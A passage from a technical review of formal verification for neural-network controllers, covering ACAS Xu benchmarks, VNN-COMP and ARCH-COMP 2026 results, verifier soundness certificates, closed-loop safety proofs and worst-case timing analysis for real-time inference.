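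The theorem also does not show that any particular controller is hard to verify. It concerns the worst case, and trained controllers are not built to encode logic problems. Many controllers also have few inputs, which limits the number of cases. With two inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches state along a line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of neuron states. The theorem does not apply to single-pass bound propagation, because that method is incomplete. It is fast on every network but often returns "unknown".

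### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side.

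In 2017 Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks, in runs that took from seconds to days. One property failed on 35 networks, but this was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, which the property did not account for. In another failure, the counterexample confirmed a real mismatch, also seen in simulations, between a network and the lookup table. The developers planned to retrain the network.

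The same networks are now a standard benchmark in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. It applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The table compares Reluplex with one of the three, PyRAT:

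| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved on 41 networks in 110 hours altogether, timed out on 4 | Proved on all 45, in under 3 seconds each |
| 5: for a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6: for a distant intruder, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10.3 seconds |
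| 7: with a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out | Refuted in 1.8 seconds |

The competition numbers its queries without naming the properties, so the comparison assumes that the numbering follows the original order. The results are consistent with that assumption. Faster hardware explains only part of the change, since a tool called nnenum proved the same number of properties without a graphics processor.

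None of the ten properties states that two aircraft will stay apart. That also depends on how they move after each piece of advice.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

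| Tool | Score | Queries settled | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 (53%) | 1 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN had also won the year before, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Vibecheck was new, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

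The best tools have now solved nearly all the benchmarks that concern control and computer systems:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Best result | Tools that settled everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 of 186 | 3 |
| Controller that steers a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 60 of 60 | 9 |
| Safety certificates for common control tasks | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 | 3 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 80 of 80 | 2 |
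| Database and video-streaming networks | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 | 1 |

On the quadrotor benchmark, the third-best tool settled only 9 queries, so the choice of tool can determine whether a proof succeeds. The power-flow benchmark was also nearly complete, with 68 of 69 queries settled. In a smaller extended track, four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity queries on the ACAS Xu networks, which suggests that the problem Zangooei and colleagues found in slicing controllers is not limited to telecommunications.

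Image classifiers remain harder to verify. On a benchmark of robustly trained classifiers chosen for their difficulty, the best tool settled 38 of 60 queries. On traffic-sign networks with binary weights, the tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of 45 queries but produced no proofs.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 18 queries on an image network with 138 million weights, though some of those queries let only a few pixels change. Gurobi left over half the queries open on one of the CMARS slicing networks, which has only 96 neurons. The number of neurons that can be either active or inactive within the input region matters more, because only those require splitting. ReluSplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more such neurons, which makes the same property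 harder to prove.

Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes, because it does none. It runs only an attack followed by linear relaxation with adjustable slopes. It settled 46% of all queries and proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a large program and may have bugs. A false counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that the output satisfies the property. A false proof is dangerous, and the competition detects one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

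The scores are therefore weaker evidence of soundness than they appear. SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's outputs, got full marks on the taxiing benchmark, although its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries on a benchmark of vision transformers, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The designers of that benchmark had filtered out most queries with known counterexamples, so other tools had little chance of exposing a mistake.

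The penalty counts are just as hard to interpret, because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. The tool Agate collected 955 penalties, and its developer blames much of its poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Tools can also contradict each other without being penalized. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control queries, alpha-beta-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so they must have disagreed on at least one query. Neither lost points, because the rules tolerate counterexamples that miss a violation by a tiny numerical margin.

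Benchmarks with known answers give firmer evidence. The designer of one generated 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT formulas and turned them into networks, using a construction based on the one in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools got all 100 right. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. Members of the alpha-beta-CROWN team designed it, and their own tool received its only penalty of the competition on it. The developers of ACT also use a check that doesn't require known answers. They run the network on sample inputs and compare the results with the bounds the verifier has computed. If any value falls outside its bounds, the verifier has a fault.

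All these tests can reveal a faulty verifier but cannot vouch for a particular proof. For that, a verifier can produce a certificate that a much simpler program checks. Take the branch of the example in which only the first neuron is active, and the claim that y stays below 2.1. A counterexample in this branch would need

x1 + x2 ≥ 2.1, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1.

Adding the last two inequalities gives x1 + x2 ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate for this branch is the list of inequalities to add and the multiplier for each (here 1, 1 and 1). A complete certificate also lists the splits, so the checker can confirm that the branches cover every case.

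*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes certificates of this kind that use exact fractions. Exact fractions also remove rounding errors, which Katz and colleagues monitored in Reluplex but could not rule out. The paper proves that with d variables, such a contradiction never needs more than d + 1 inequalities, which is three in the example.

Few verifiers produce certificates so far, and the size of the certificates is one obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shrinks them by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. Another obstacle is that many verifiers first simplify the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate for these verifiers. One part shows that the property holds for the simplified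 network, and the other shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The competition's organisers do not yet require certificates but hope to eventually.

Until then, the practical safeguard is a second verifier, provided it is independent of the first. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as alpha-beta-CROWN, so a fault in the library could cause both to give wrong results. Even a valid certificate covers only the network and property as the verifier parsed them. Until 2026, competitors each wrote their own parser for the competition's specification files, and these parsers differed subtly. A new version of the format, with a formal grammar and shared parsers, should remove that source of error.

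### Choosing a method

The results suggest the following starting points. The limits are rough, because difficulty also depends on the width of the input region.

| Network and property | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Up to about ten inputs and a few hundred ReLU neurons | Linear relaxation with input splitting |
| Tens of inputs and up to about 100 ReLU neurons | MILP with tight limits on each neuron, alongside neuron splitting |
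| Larger ReLU networks, small changes around one input | Linear relaxation with neuron splitting, on a graphics processor |
| Smooth functions such as tanh or sine | Linear relaxation with splitting, since the exact encodings above need straight pieces |
| A proof that others must be able to check | A verifier that produces certificates, such as Marabou |

Input splitting works best with few inputs because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes with five inputs, but 524,288 with the 19 inputs of a slicing controller such as CMARS. For that controller, an engineer should first search for a counterexample, since finding one in seconds saves hours of attempted proof. If the search fails, it makes sense to run a MILP solver and alpha-beta-CROWN in parallel, because they may fail on different queries, as they did with Pensieve.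 If both run out of time, the engineer can divide the operating range into smaller regions, starting with the busy states in which the railway most needs its blocks, or train a smaller network and try to verify that.

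## Proving that the controller and the system it controls stay safe together

A proof about the network alone covers one decision at a time, but most safety requirements concern the result of many decisions. For example, suppose a buffer in the base station can hold 100 packets. In each step, the controller chooses how many packets to send, and then up to 20 new packets arrive. A verifier has proved that the controller sends at least 15 packets whenever 80 or more are waiting. If the buffer starts with 80 packets, it holds at most 85 after one step, which is safe. But if the controller sends only 15 packets and 20 arrive in every step, the buffer reaches 100 after four steps and overflows in the fifth, even though every decision satisfied the proven property.

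*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so its current state counts as safe, but because of a mistake several decisions earlier, no later action can prevent the collision.

Finding such mistakes with a proof requires a model of the plant as well as the network. Let g(x) = f(x, π(x)) be one step of the closed loop. Some methods follow g for a fixed number of steps, while others prove a fact about a single step that also holds for every later step.

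### Unrolling the loop

The most direct method writes out k steps in full,

x(1) = g(x(0)), x(2) = g(x(1)), ..., x(k) = g(x(k−1)),

and asks a solver whether any permitted starting state x(0) leads to an unsafe state among them. whiRL, the 2021 tool for learned controllers in computer networks, worked this way. If the solver finds such a state, the engineer gets a complete run from start to failure and can replay it. If it finds none, the system is safe for k steps, and step k + 1 remains open. In the buffer example, a check of four steps would pass and a check of five would fail.

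The computation required grows quickly because each step adds another copy of the network. A slicing controller with 96 neurons that decides four times a second becomes a network of 23,040 neurons after one minute. Unrolling is therefore better at finding short failures than at proving long runs safe. Newer tools still unroll the loop but no longer solve the resulting problem exactly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which turns the steps into one large graph and applies bound propagation to it.

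### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis follows a set of states instead of a single run. It starts from the set R(0) of all permitted starting states and computes sets such that

R(t+1) contains g(x) for every x in R(t).

If none of the sets up to step T overlaps the unsafe states, the closed loop is safe for T steps. For a plant that moves continuously, the tool must also enclose the states the plant passes through between two decisions. If R(t+1) fits inside R(t) for some t, no run can leave R(t), and the guarantee extends to unlimited time.

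The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each step. Suppose a controller corrects half of a drone's height error in every step, so that the error x becomes x − x/2. If x starts between −10 and 10 cm, it lies between −5 and 5 cm after one step. Simple interval arithmetic bounds x and x/2 separately, which gives −15 to 15 cm. After ten steps, the true error is at most 0.01 cm, but the computed bound is almost 6 metres, so the analysis fails even though the drone is stable.

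Better tools avoid this by tracking how the correction depends on x. They describe the state and the action as functions of the same starting values, for example as polynomials with a small error term (Taylor models). This works well over short horizons, but every step leaves some error, so long horizons are hard.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that turns a claim about all future steps into a claim about one. The oldest kind, the Lyapunov function, proves stability. Li and colleagues state its conditions for an equilibrium x*, such as a drone hovering at its target:

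- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

V is like a measure of energy that falls with every step. If both conditions hold near x*, runs that start close enough stay close and approach x*. To find which starting states are close enough, the engineer looks for a level c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the region the verifier checked. Since V falls, a run that starts below c can't leave that region.

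A verifier can't prove a strict decrease at the equilibrium x*, where V is zero, so in practice the condition includes a small tolerance. An example by Li and colleagues requires V to fall by a tenth at each step, with a tolerance of one millionth. This proves that V eventually drops to about 10^-5, so the system ends up very near x* but may not reach it.

Stability is the right goal for a drone, but a radio cell whose load changes all day has no single state to settle into. A barrier certificate requires only that the system stay out of trouble. It is a function B such that

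- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(g(x)) ≤ 0 as well.

A run starts where B is at most zero and can never get to where B is positive, so it is safe for unlimited time. (Engineers can also use barrier functions during operation, to filter the controller's actions.)

Finding V or B is the hard part. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate, then use a verifier to check the conditions. This is harder than checking the controller alone because the check covers the certificate, the controller and the plant together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) noted that nobody had verified learned barrier certificates for continuous-time plants with anything beyond simple linear controllers. Verifiers have improved since then, and the best ones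 settled every query about safety certificates in VNN-COMP 2026, though those queries had at most six inputs.

### A buffer that never overflows

For the buffer, a certificate is easy to find by hand. Let b(t) be the number of packets waiting at step t, s(t) the number the controller sends and a(t) the number that then arrive:

b(t+1) = max(b(t) − s(t), 0) + a(t), with a(t) ≤ 20.

Suppose the controller provably sends at least 20 packets whenever 80 or more are waiting. If fewer than 80 are waiting, the buffer holds at most 99 after the next step, even if the controller sends nothing. If 80 to 100 are waiting, at least 20 leave and at most 20 arrive, so the number doesn't grow. A buffer that starts with at most 100 packets therefore never overflows. In the previous method's terms, B(b) = b − 100 is a barrier certificate.

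The only fact about the network that this argument requires is that its output is at least 20 for every input with 80 to 100 packets waiting and all other measurements in their normal ranges. An ordinary network verifier can check this because it concerns a single decision. The proof doesn't require unrolling the control loop over multiple time steps, and the guarantee has no time limit.

The proof depends on the bound on arrivals. If the buffer is full and 21 packets arrive while the controller sends 20, the buffer overflows in that step, even if the network has been verified. No controller can enforce this bound. The operator could enforce it by discarding every packet after the twentieth before it reaches the buffer, but those packets would still be lost.

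Two other assumptions are easier to miss. The first is that the controller sends packets before new ones arrive. If the order is reversed, a buffer that already holds 100 packets overflows at once, and the argument works only if the buffer starts with at most 80 packets and the controller sends at least 20 whenever the buffer holds 60 or more. The second is that the controller sends packets directly. A slicing controller reserves radio blocks instead, so the engineer has to show that the reserved blocks carry 20 packets even on the worst channel the guarantee covers.

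### Safety envelopes in differential dynamic logic

The rule "send anything you like, but at least 20 if 80 or more are waiting" is a control envelope, which lists the actions permitted in each state and leaves the choice among them to the controller. The proof covers every controller that keeps to the list. Control engineers have already proved envelopes safe for trains, cars and aircraft, and VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, reuses those proofs for neural networks.

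These proofs are written in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems in which a program controls continuous physical motion. A typical statement is

φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ,

which means that if φ holds at the start, then ψ holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the plant moves. VerSAILLE proceeds as follows:

1. The engineer proves the statement with the envelope in the place of ctrl, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof contains an invariant, a condition that holds after every round (for the buffer, b ≤ 100).
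2. A program called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that says which actions are permitted in which states.
3. A network verifier checks that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies this formula.

Teuber and colleagues proved that if the check in step 3 succeeds, the safety guarantee carries over to the network and has no time limit. The network verifier doesn't need to analyze the plant's motion because the theorem prover has already done so.

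The formulas often contain terms that ordinary verifiers can't handle, such as the braking distance v²/(2B) of a car with speed v and maximum braking B. Teuber and colleagues wrote a second tool, Mosaic, which approximates these terms with straight pieces. If the verifier then reports a violation, Mosaic checks the original formula near that violation, which is feasible because a ReLU network is linear in a small enough region around it.

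Their main test used eight networks, each with 270 neurons, that produce climb or descend advisories to help pilots avoid another aircraft. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two of the networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one counterexample, the advisory changes from a climb to a strong descent, and six seconds later the aircraft are dangerously close. The listed regions show where a fallback controller has to take over.

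Although the guarantee is for "unlimited time", it covers a run only while all values stay in the ranges given to the verifier. In the aircraft study, it also leaves out the advice "clear of conflict". Like the buffer, it assumes that the plant behaves as modeled.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for closed loops with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The tools compute reachable sets, and the organisers do not rank them. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof in ten representative cases:

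| Task (number of plant states) | Hidden layers | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 decisions | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle (4) | 1 of 500 | 10 s, 50 decisions | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control (6) | 3 of 64 | 3 s, 30 decisions | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller (4) | Not stated | 1 s, 20 decisions | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
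| Quadrotor (12) | 3 of 64 | 5 s, 50 decisions | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller (4) | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 decisions | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller (4) | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 decisions | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Cart with a rotating weight (4) | 3, size not stated | 20 s, 20 decisions | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| CartPole (4) | Not stated | 10 s, 500 decisions | 227, smaller starting set | Unknown | No result |
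| Spacecraft docking (4) | 2 of 256 | 40 s, 40 decisions | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, far fewer than verifiers can sometimes handle for a single decision. The horizons are also short. A slicing controller that makes four decisions a second would make CartPole's 500 decisions in about two minutes, and 50 decisions in 12.5 seconds. All the benchmarks also come with exact equations for the plant, which nobody has for a radio network.

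Some safety proofs cover only a small part of a benchmark's starting states. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, CORA proved the property only after its developers cut the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its width, leaving under 3% (0.4^4) of the original set. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set with 1% of the original width in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. For spacecraft docking, it succeeded when the ranges of the two starting speeds were halved. Nobody has yet solved the full docking benchmark, although simulated runs look safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its curved safety limit, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's reachable set also grew out of control.

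No tool is best on every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor property a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 1,024 parts. But CORA couldn't settle the double pendulum problem, which CROWN-Reach settled in about a minute by splitting the starting set into 225 parts.

Some disagreements between tools arise because they model the system differently. The fourth tool, immrax, refuted the single-pendulum property that the other three proved. In immrax's model, the controller adjusts its action continuously, whereas in the benchmark it holds each action for 0.05 seconds, so the results concern different systems. For attitude control, the report's table lists immrax's result as a refutation, but its text describes the result as a proof.

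Changing how time is modeled can also reverse a result. Akinwande and colleagues repeated the benchmarks with a plant model that moves in one straight step between controller decisions. Sampled runs then violated three properties that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach had all proved for continuous motion. In this setting, CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 cases and CORA solved 8, counting cases where the property is false and the tool computed the reachable set. CLIPPER proved 6 of the 8 properties that hold.

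The collision-avoidance result depends on an assumption about the pilot, just as the buffer result depends on the number of arrivals. The property should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools checked one fixed way of choosing at a time. From a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle value, but not if the pilot always picks the value that brings them closer together.

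### Refining the analysis

When a proof fails, the engineer first has to find out whether the controller is unsafe or the analysis is too loose. CORA starts with random simulations. If one violates the property, CORA recomputes that run with reachable sets to rule out a numerical error. It used this method to show in 7 seconds that the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables, violates its property.

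If simulations find nothing, splitting the starting set often helps, as input splitting does for a single network. It has the same drawback with many variables. CLIPPER can also split the set of states at a later step, where the error builds up. In two tests with 96 parts each, this made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start did, and took 15% to 25% more computing time.

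Shrinking the starting set, as in CartPole, is another way to get a proof, but of a weaker claim. This is acceptable if something else ensures that the system starts in the smaller set.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers in the table have the same size and the same task, which is to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. The difference comes from how they were trained. The standard controller learned from individual states. For the robust one, the developers replaced each state with a small set of states around it and adjusted the weights according to the outputs for the whole set. The network learned to react similarly to similar states, which keeps the reachable sets small.

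A gain this large exceeds most differences between the tools, which suggests that it is worth choosing a verification method before training the controller. The gain depends on the tool, however, and was a factor of six for CROWN-Reach. One pair of networks is also too little evidence to tell how much this kind of training reduces performance on harder tasks.

### Training against the property itself

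Developers can also reward a neural network for satisfying the property they want to prove. *Canopy* does this for congestion control, where a controller sets the maximum amount of data a computer may have in transit at once (the congestion window). Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) published an earlier version as *C3*.

Yang and colleagues built on Orca, a learned controller that adjusts the window chosen by the standard algorithm TCP Cubic. Orca's network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the new window is 2^(2a) times Cubic's, or between a quarter and four times its size. They wanted the window not to grow if queueing delay has been high for several steps, and not to shrink if it has been low. For a separately trained controller, they required that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by at most 1%.

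A verifier that only answers yes or no is little help in training, because an untrained network nearly always fails. Yang and colleagues therefore compute a score at every training step:

1. They take the whole range of delays that the property covers and keep the other inputs at their current values.
2. They divide this range into five parts and compute, for each part, an interval that contains every possible change in the window.
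3. The score is the share of the interval that the property permits. If the window must not grow and the interval runs from −30 to +10 packets, the score is 0.75.
4. The network's reward is 75% the usual reward for speed and low delay, and 25% this score.

Orca's ordinary training raised the usual reward but lowered the score, so the controller performed better on average but moved further from a proof.

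They tested the controllers on 22 patterns of changing network capacity, 18 of them artificial and four taken from real networks, with a finer division into 50 parts. The table gives the share of decisions for which all 50 parts passed, and the ranges cover different kinds of patterns and buffer sizes:

| Property | Trained with the score | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| High delay: window must not grow | 50% to 66% | Lower by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6 |
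| Low delay: window must not shrink | 62% to 71% | Lower by a factor of 1.8 to 6.5 |
| 5% error in delay: window changes by at most 1% | 44% to 70% | Under 5% |

The new controller's actual performance improved too. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower with large ones. When the delay measurements contained errors, its use of the available capacity fell by at most 2%, while Orca's fell by up to 18%. However, the new controller used 7.5% less capacity on highly variable links with large buffers, and it trained at about a fifth of the speed.

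These percentages are far from a safety proof. Between a third and a half of the decisions at high delay had no complete proof, although some of them may be safe and unproven only because the intervals are too wide. Each proof also holds only for the values the other measurements had at that moment. Above all, the method has no model of the network, so it proves nothing about how a series of decisions affects the queue. It makes a controller more likely to pass a later closed-loop proof but can't replace that proof.

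### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining changes the whole controller and may break what worked before. Kresse and colleagues instead change only the decisions that prevented the proof. Blocking the last unsafe action isn't enough, as the car that can no longer stop shows, so their method, ReachECO, works backwards:

1. It computes reachable sets until it finds a state from which the controller's action may lead to an unsafe one.
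2. It looks for another action from which the system can stay safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there, now with a safe continuation that is one step longer.
3. A solver combines all the required changes into one controller that stays close to the original.
4. The analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in an average of 19 seconds and proved them safe for unlimited time. It needed only the definition of a collision and the hint that full braking might help. When also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller's decisions. With the same information, fine-tuning on the verifier's counterexamples also produced a provably safe controller, but it changed 97% of the decisions.

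In a second task, a car drives to a goal. A thousand simulated runs were safe, but the reachable sets included a possible violation after three steps. The simulations may have missed a real violation, or the analysis may have been too cautious. ReachECO changed 39 decisions in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. It also produced provably safe controllers for the spacecraft-docking task.

These controllers, however, consist of lookup tables rather than ordinary neural networks. The tables divide the states into cells and assign one action to each, so a repair can change one cell without changing the others. A ReLU network has no such cells. When Kresse and colleagues patched one with an older method, the patch added 2,350 parameters, and their verifier couldn't process the result.

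When the envelope is simple, a much cruder repair is enough for an ordinary network. If a verifier finds that the slicing controller sends only 15 packets when 85 are waiting, the engineer can add a rule after the network that raises the output to at least 20 packets whenever 80 or more are waiting. The cell must have the capacity to send those 20 packets, and if several slices have such a rule, it needs enough capacity for all of them at once. With this rule, the overflow proof no longer depends on the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining.

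## Showing that every decision arrives in time

The closed-loop proofs assume that the controller acts on a state at the moment it measures it. In x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), computing π takes no time. On real hardware, the measurement has to reach the controller, the network has to run and the action has to travel back, and meanwhile the queue grows or the aircraft moves on. To meet a hard deadline D, the engineer has to show that in every single cycle

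measurement + transport + inference + actuation ≤ D.

### Dividing the budget

Villa, Belgiovine and colleagues (2025), in *Programmable GPU-Accelerated dApps for Real-Time Edge Inference and ISAC*, timed each phase of such a loop on a working 5G base station. A dApp received the radio samples of one slot (734 KB), computed the average power in each resource block and sent back a control message. The times are in microseconds:

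| Phase | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the samples from the graphics processor (GPU) to main memory | 26.0 | 36.3 |
| Wake the program that exports them | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Copy them into memory shared with the dApp | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| Tell the dApp that they are ready | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| Compute | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Send the control message | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| Hand it to the base station | 3.1 | 4.1 |
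| Whole loop | 122.5 | At most 140.7 |

The computation takes less than a third of the total, so a benchmark of the network alone would miss most of the delay. Even this total slightly understates the delay of a working controller, because the base station received the control message but changed no settings, and averaging power takes less computation than running a trained network. The team's neural network for locating a person from radio echoes ran live in 241 µs.

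### Why an average proves nothing

A 5G slot often lasts 500 µs, so there are 2,000 slots a second. A controller that decides once per slot and meets its deadline 99.99% of the time still misses it every five seconds on average, or 17,280 times a day. The average computing time can look normal despite these misses, just as the average packet delay can look normal when one packet takes a second.

Typical and worst times can move in opposite directions. O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko (2026), in *Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN*, timed a minimal GPU step on one slot's data, first on an idle computer and then with a live radio cell running on the same machine. With the cell running, the median fell from 58 to 13 µs, but the time that 99.9% of runs stayed within (the P99.9) rose from 119 to 801 µs, and the slowest runs no longer fitted into a slot.

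### Worst-case execution time from the program

Static analysis derives an upper bound on execution time without running the program:

1. List the possible paths through the program, with a limit on how often each loop repeats.
2. Use a model of the processor to find the most clock cycles that each stretch of instructions can take.
3. Find the path with the largest total.

The first and third steps are hard for programs whose execution path depends on their data. A feed-forward network is unusually easy to analyze because it performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input, and a ReLU can be a single instruction that returns the larger of zero and its input.

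One of the CMARS slicing networks has 19 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and 30 outputs, so it needs 19·32 + 32·32 + 32·30 = 2,592 multiplications. If a simple processor takes at most ten cycles for each, including fetching the weight and adding the result, the total is at most 25,920 cycles, or 0.26 ms at 100 MHz. That is about a thousandth of the slicing controller's 250 ms interval. The three-layer versions add only another 1,024 multiplications, so their running time is just as easy to bound, even though solvers ran out of time trying to prove properties of them.

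The ten-cycle limit becomes a problem on faster processors, which keep recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory. Fetching a weight from main memory can take many times longer than fetching it from the cache. An analyser that can't prove a weight is in the cache has to assume that it isn't. If other cores use the same memory, the analyser also has to assume that their requests are served first. The resulting bound is safe but may be many times longer than the program ever takes.

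*MultiVic* (2025) avoids much of this pessimism with a processor designed for neural networks. Each core works from its own local memory, and a separate core fills these memories on a schedule fixed before the program runs. Engineers can then bound the execution time of each part separately and combine the results, although they still need a worst-case model of main memory.

### Bounds from measurement

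Where no usable model of the processor exists, engineers run the program many times under heavy load, take the longest time they saw and add a margin. How large the margin should be is a matter of judgment. The probabilistic form of this method replaces the judgment with a statistical model and looks for a time c such that

Pr(C > c) ≤ p,

where C is the execution time of one run. The analyst divides the measurements into blocks, keeps the longest time in each, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and reads c from its tail. With p = 10^-9, a program that runs 2,000 times a second would exceed c about once every six days, and a controller that decides four times a second about once in eight years.

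The fit is usually reliable only if the runs are close to independent and conditions stay the same. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, found that neither assumption held on small NVIDIA computers of the kind that robots carry. Late results came in clusters. After one miss, the chance of another was as high as 74%, compared with 0.1% if misses were independent, and the longest streak was 16 misses.

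The power setting also determines memory speed, which affects timing. Kang fitted a timing model at one memory speed and used it to choose the slowest processor speed that should still meet the deadline. Under another power setting with slower memory, 25% to 28% of results were late. Refitting the model for that setting reduced the share of late results to 0.9% or less. A measured timing bound therefore applies only to the hardware configuration and power setting used to measure it.

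### Response time on a shared core

An execution-time bound assumes that the program has the processor to itself. Response-time analysis adds the time that it spends waiting for more urgent programs. On one core, where a more urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one at any moment, the worst response time R is the smallest solution of

R = C + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ · C_j.

C is the task's own worst-case execution time, and each more urgent task j needs up to C_j of processor time every T_j. The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈R/T_j⌉ is the most times task j can start before the result is ready. Since R appears on both sides, the calculation starts with R = C and repeats until R stops changing.

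Suppose inference has to finish within a 500 µs slot, and a more urgent radio task takes 100 µs every 250 µs.

| Inference time C | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 µs | 120 + 1·100 = 220 | 120 + 1·100 = 220 | | Finishes in 220 µs |
| 320 µs | 320 + 2·100 = 520 | 320 + 3·100 = 620 | 320 + 3·100 = 620 | Misses the deadline |

The radio task takes 200 µs of each slot, so an inference longer than 300 µs is not guaranteed to finish in time. The 320 µs inference exceeds this limit, although it would fit easily on an idle core. If measurement and transport use the first 100 µs of the slot, the limit drops to 200 µs.

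Tests on the control computers of the DIII-D fusion experiment suggest that such sums work well in practice. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) ran nine small networks on one core a thousand times a second. For each network, they added up the separately measured times of the networks ahead of it in the queue. The sum predicted the network's 99th-percentile response time to within 5% typically and 20% at worst.

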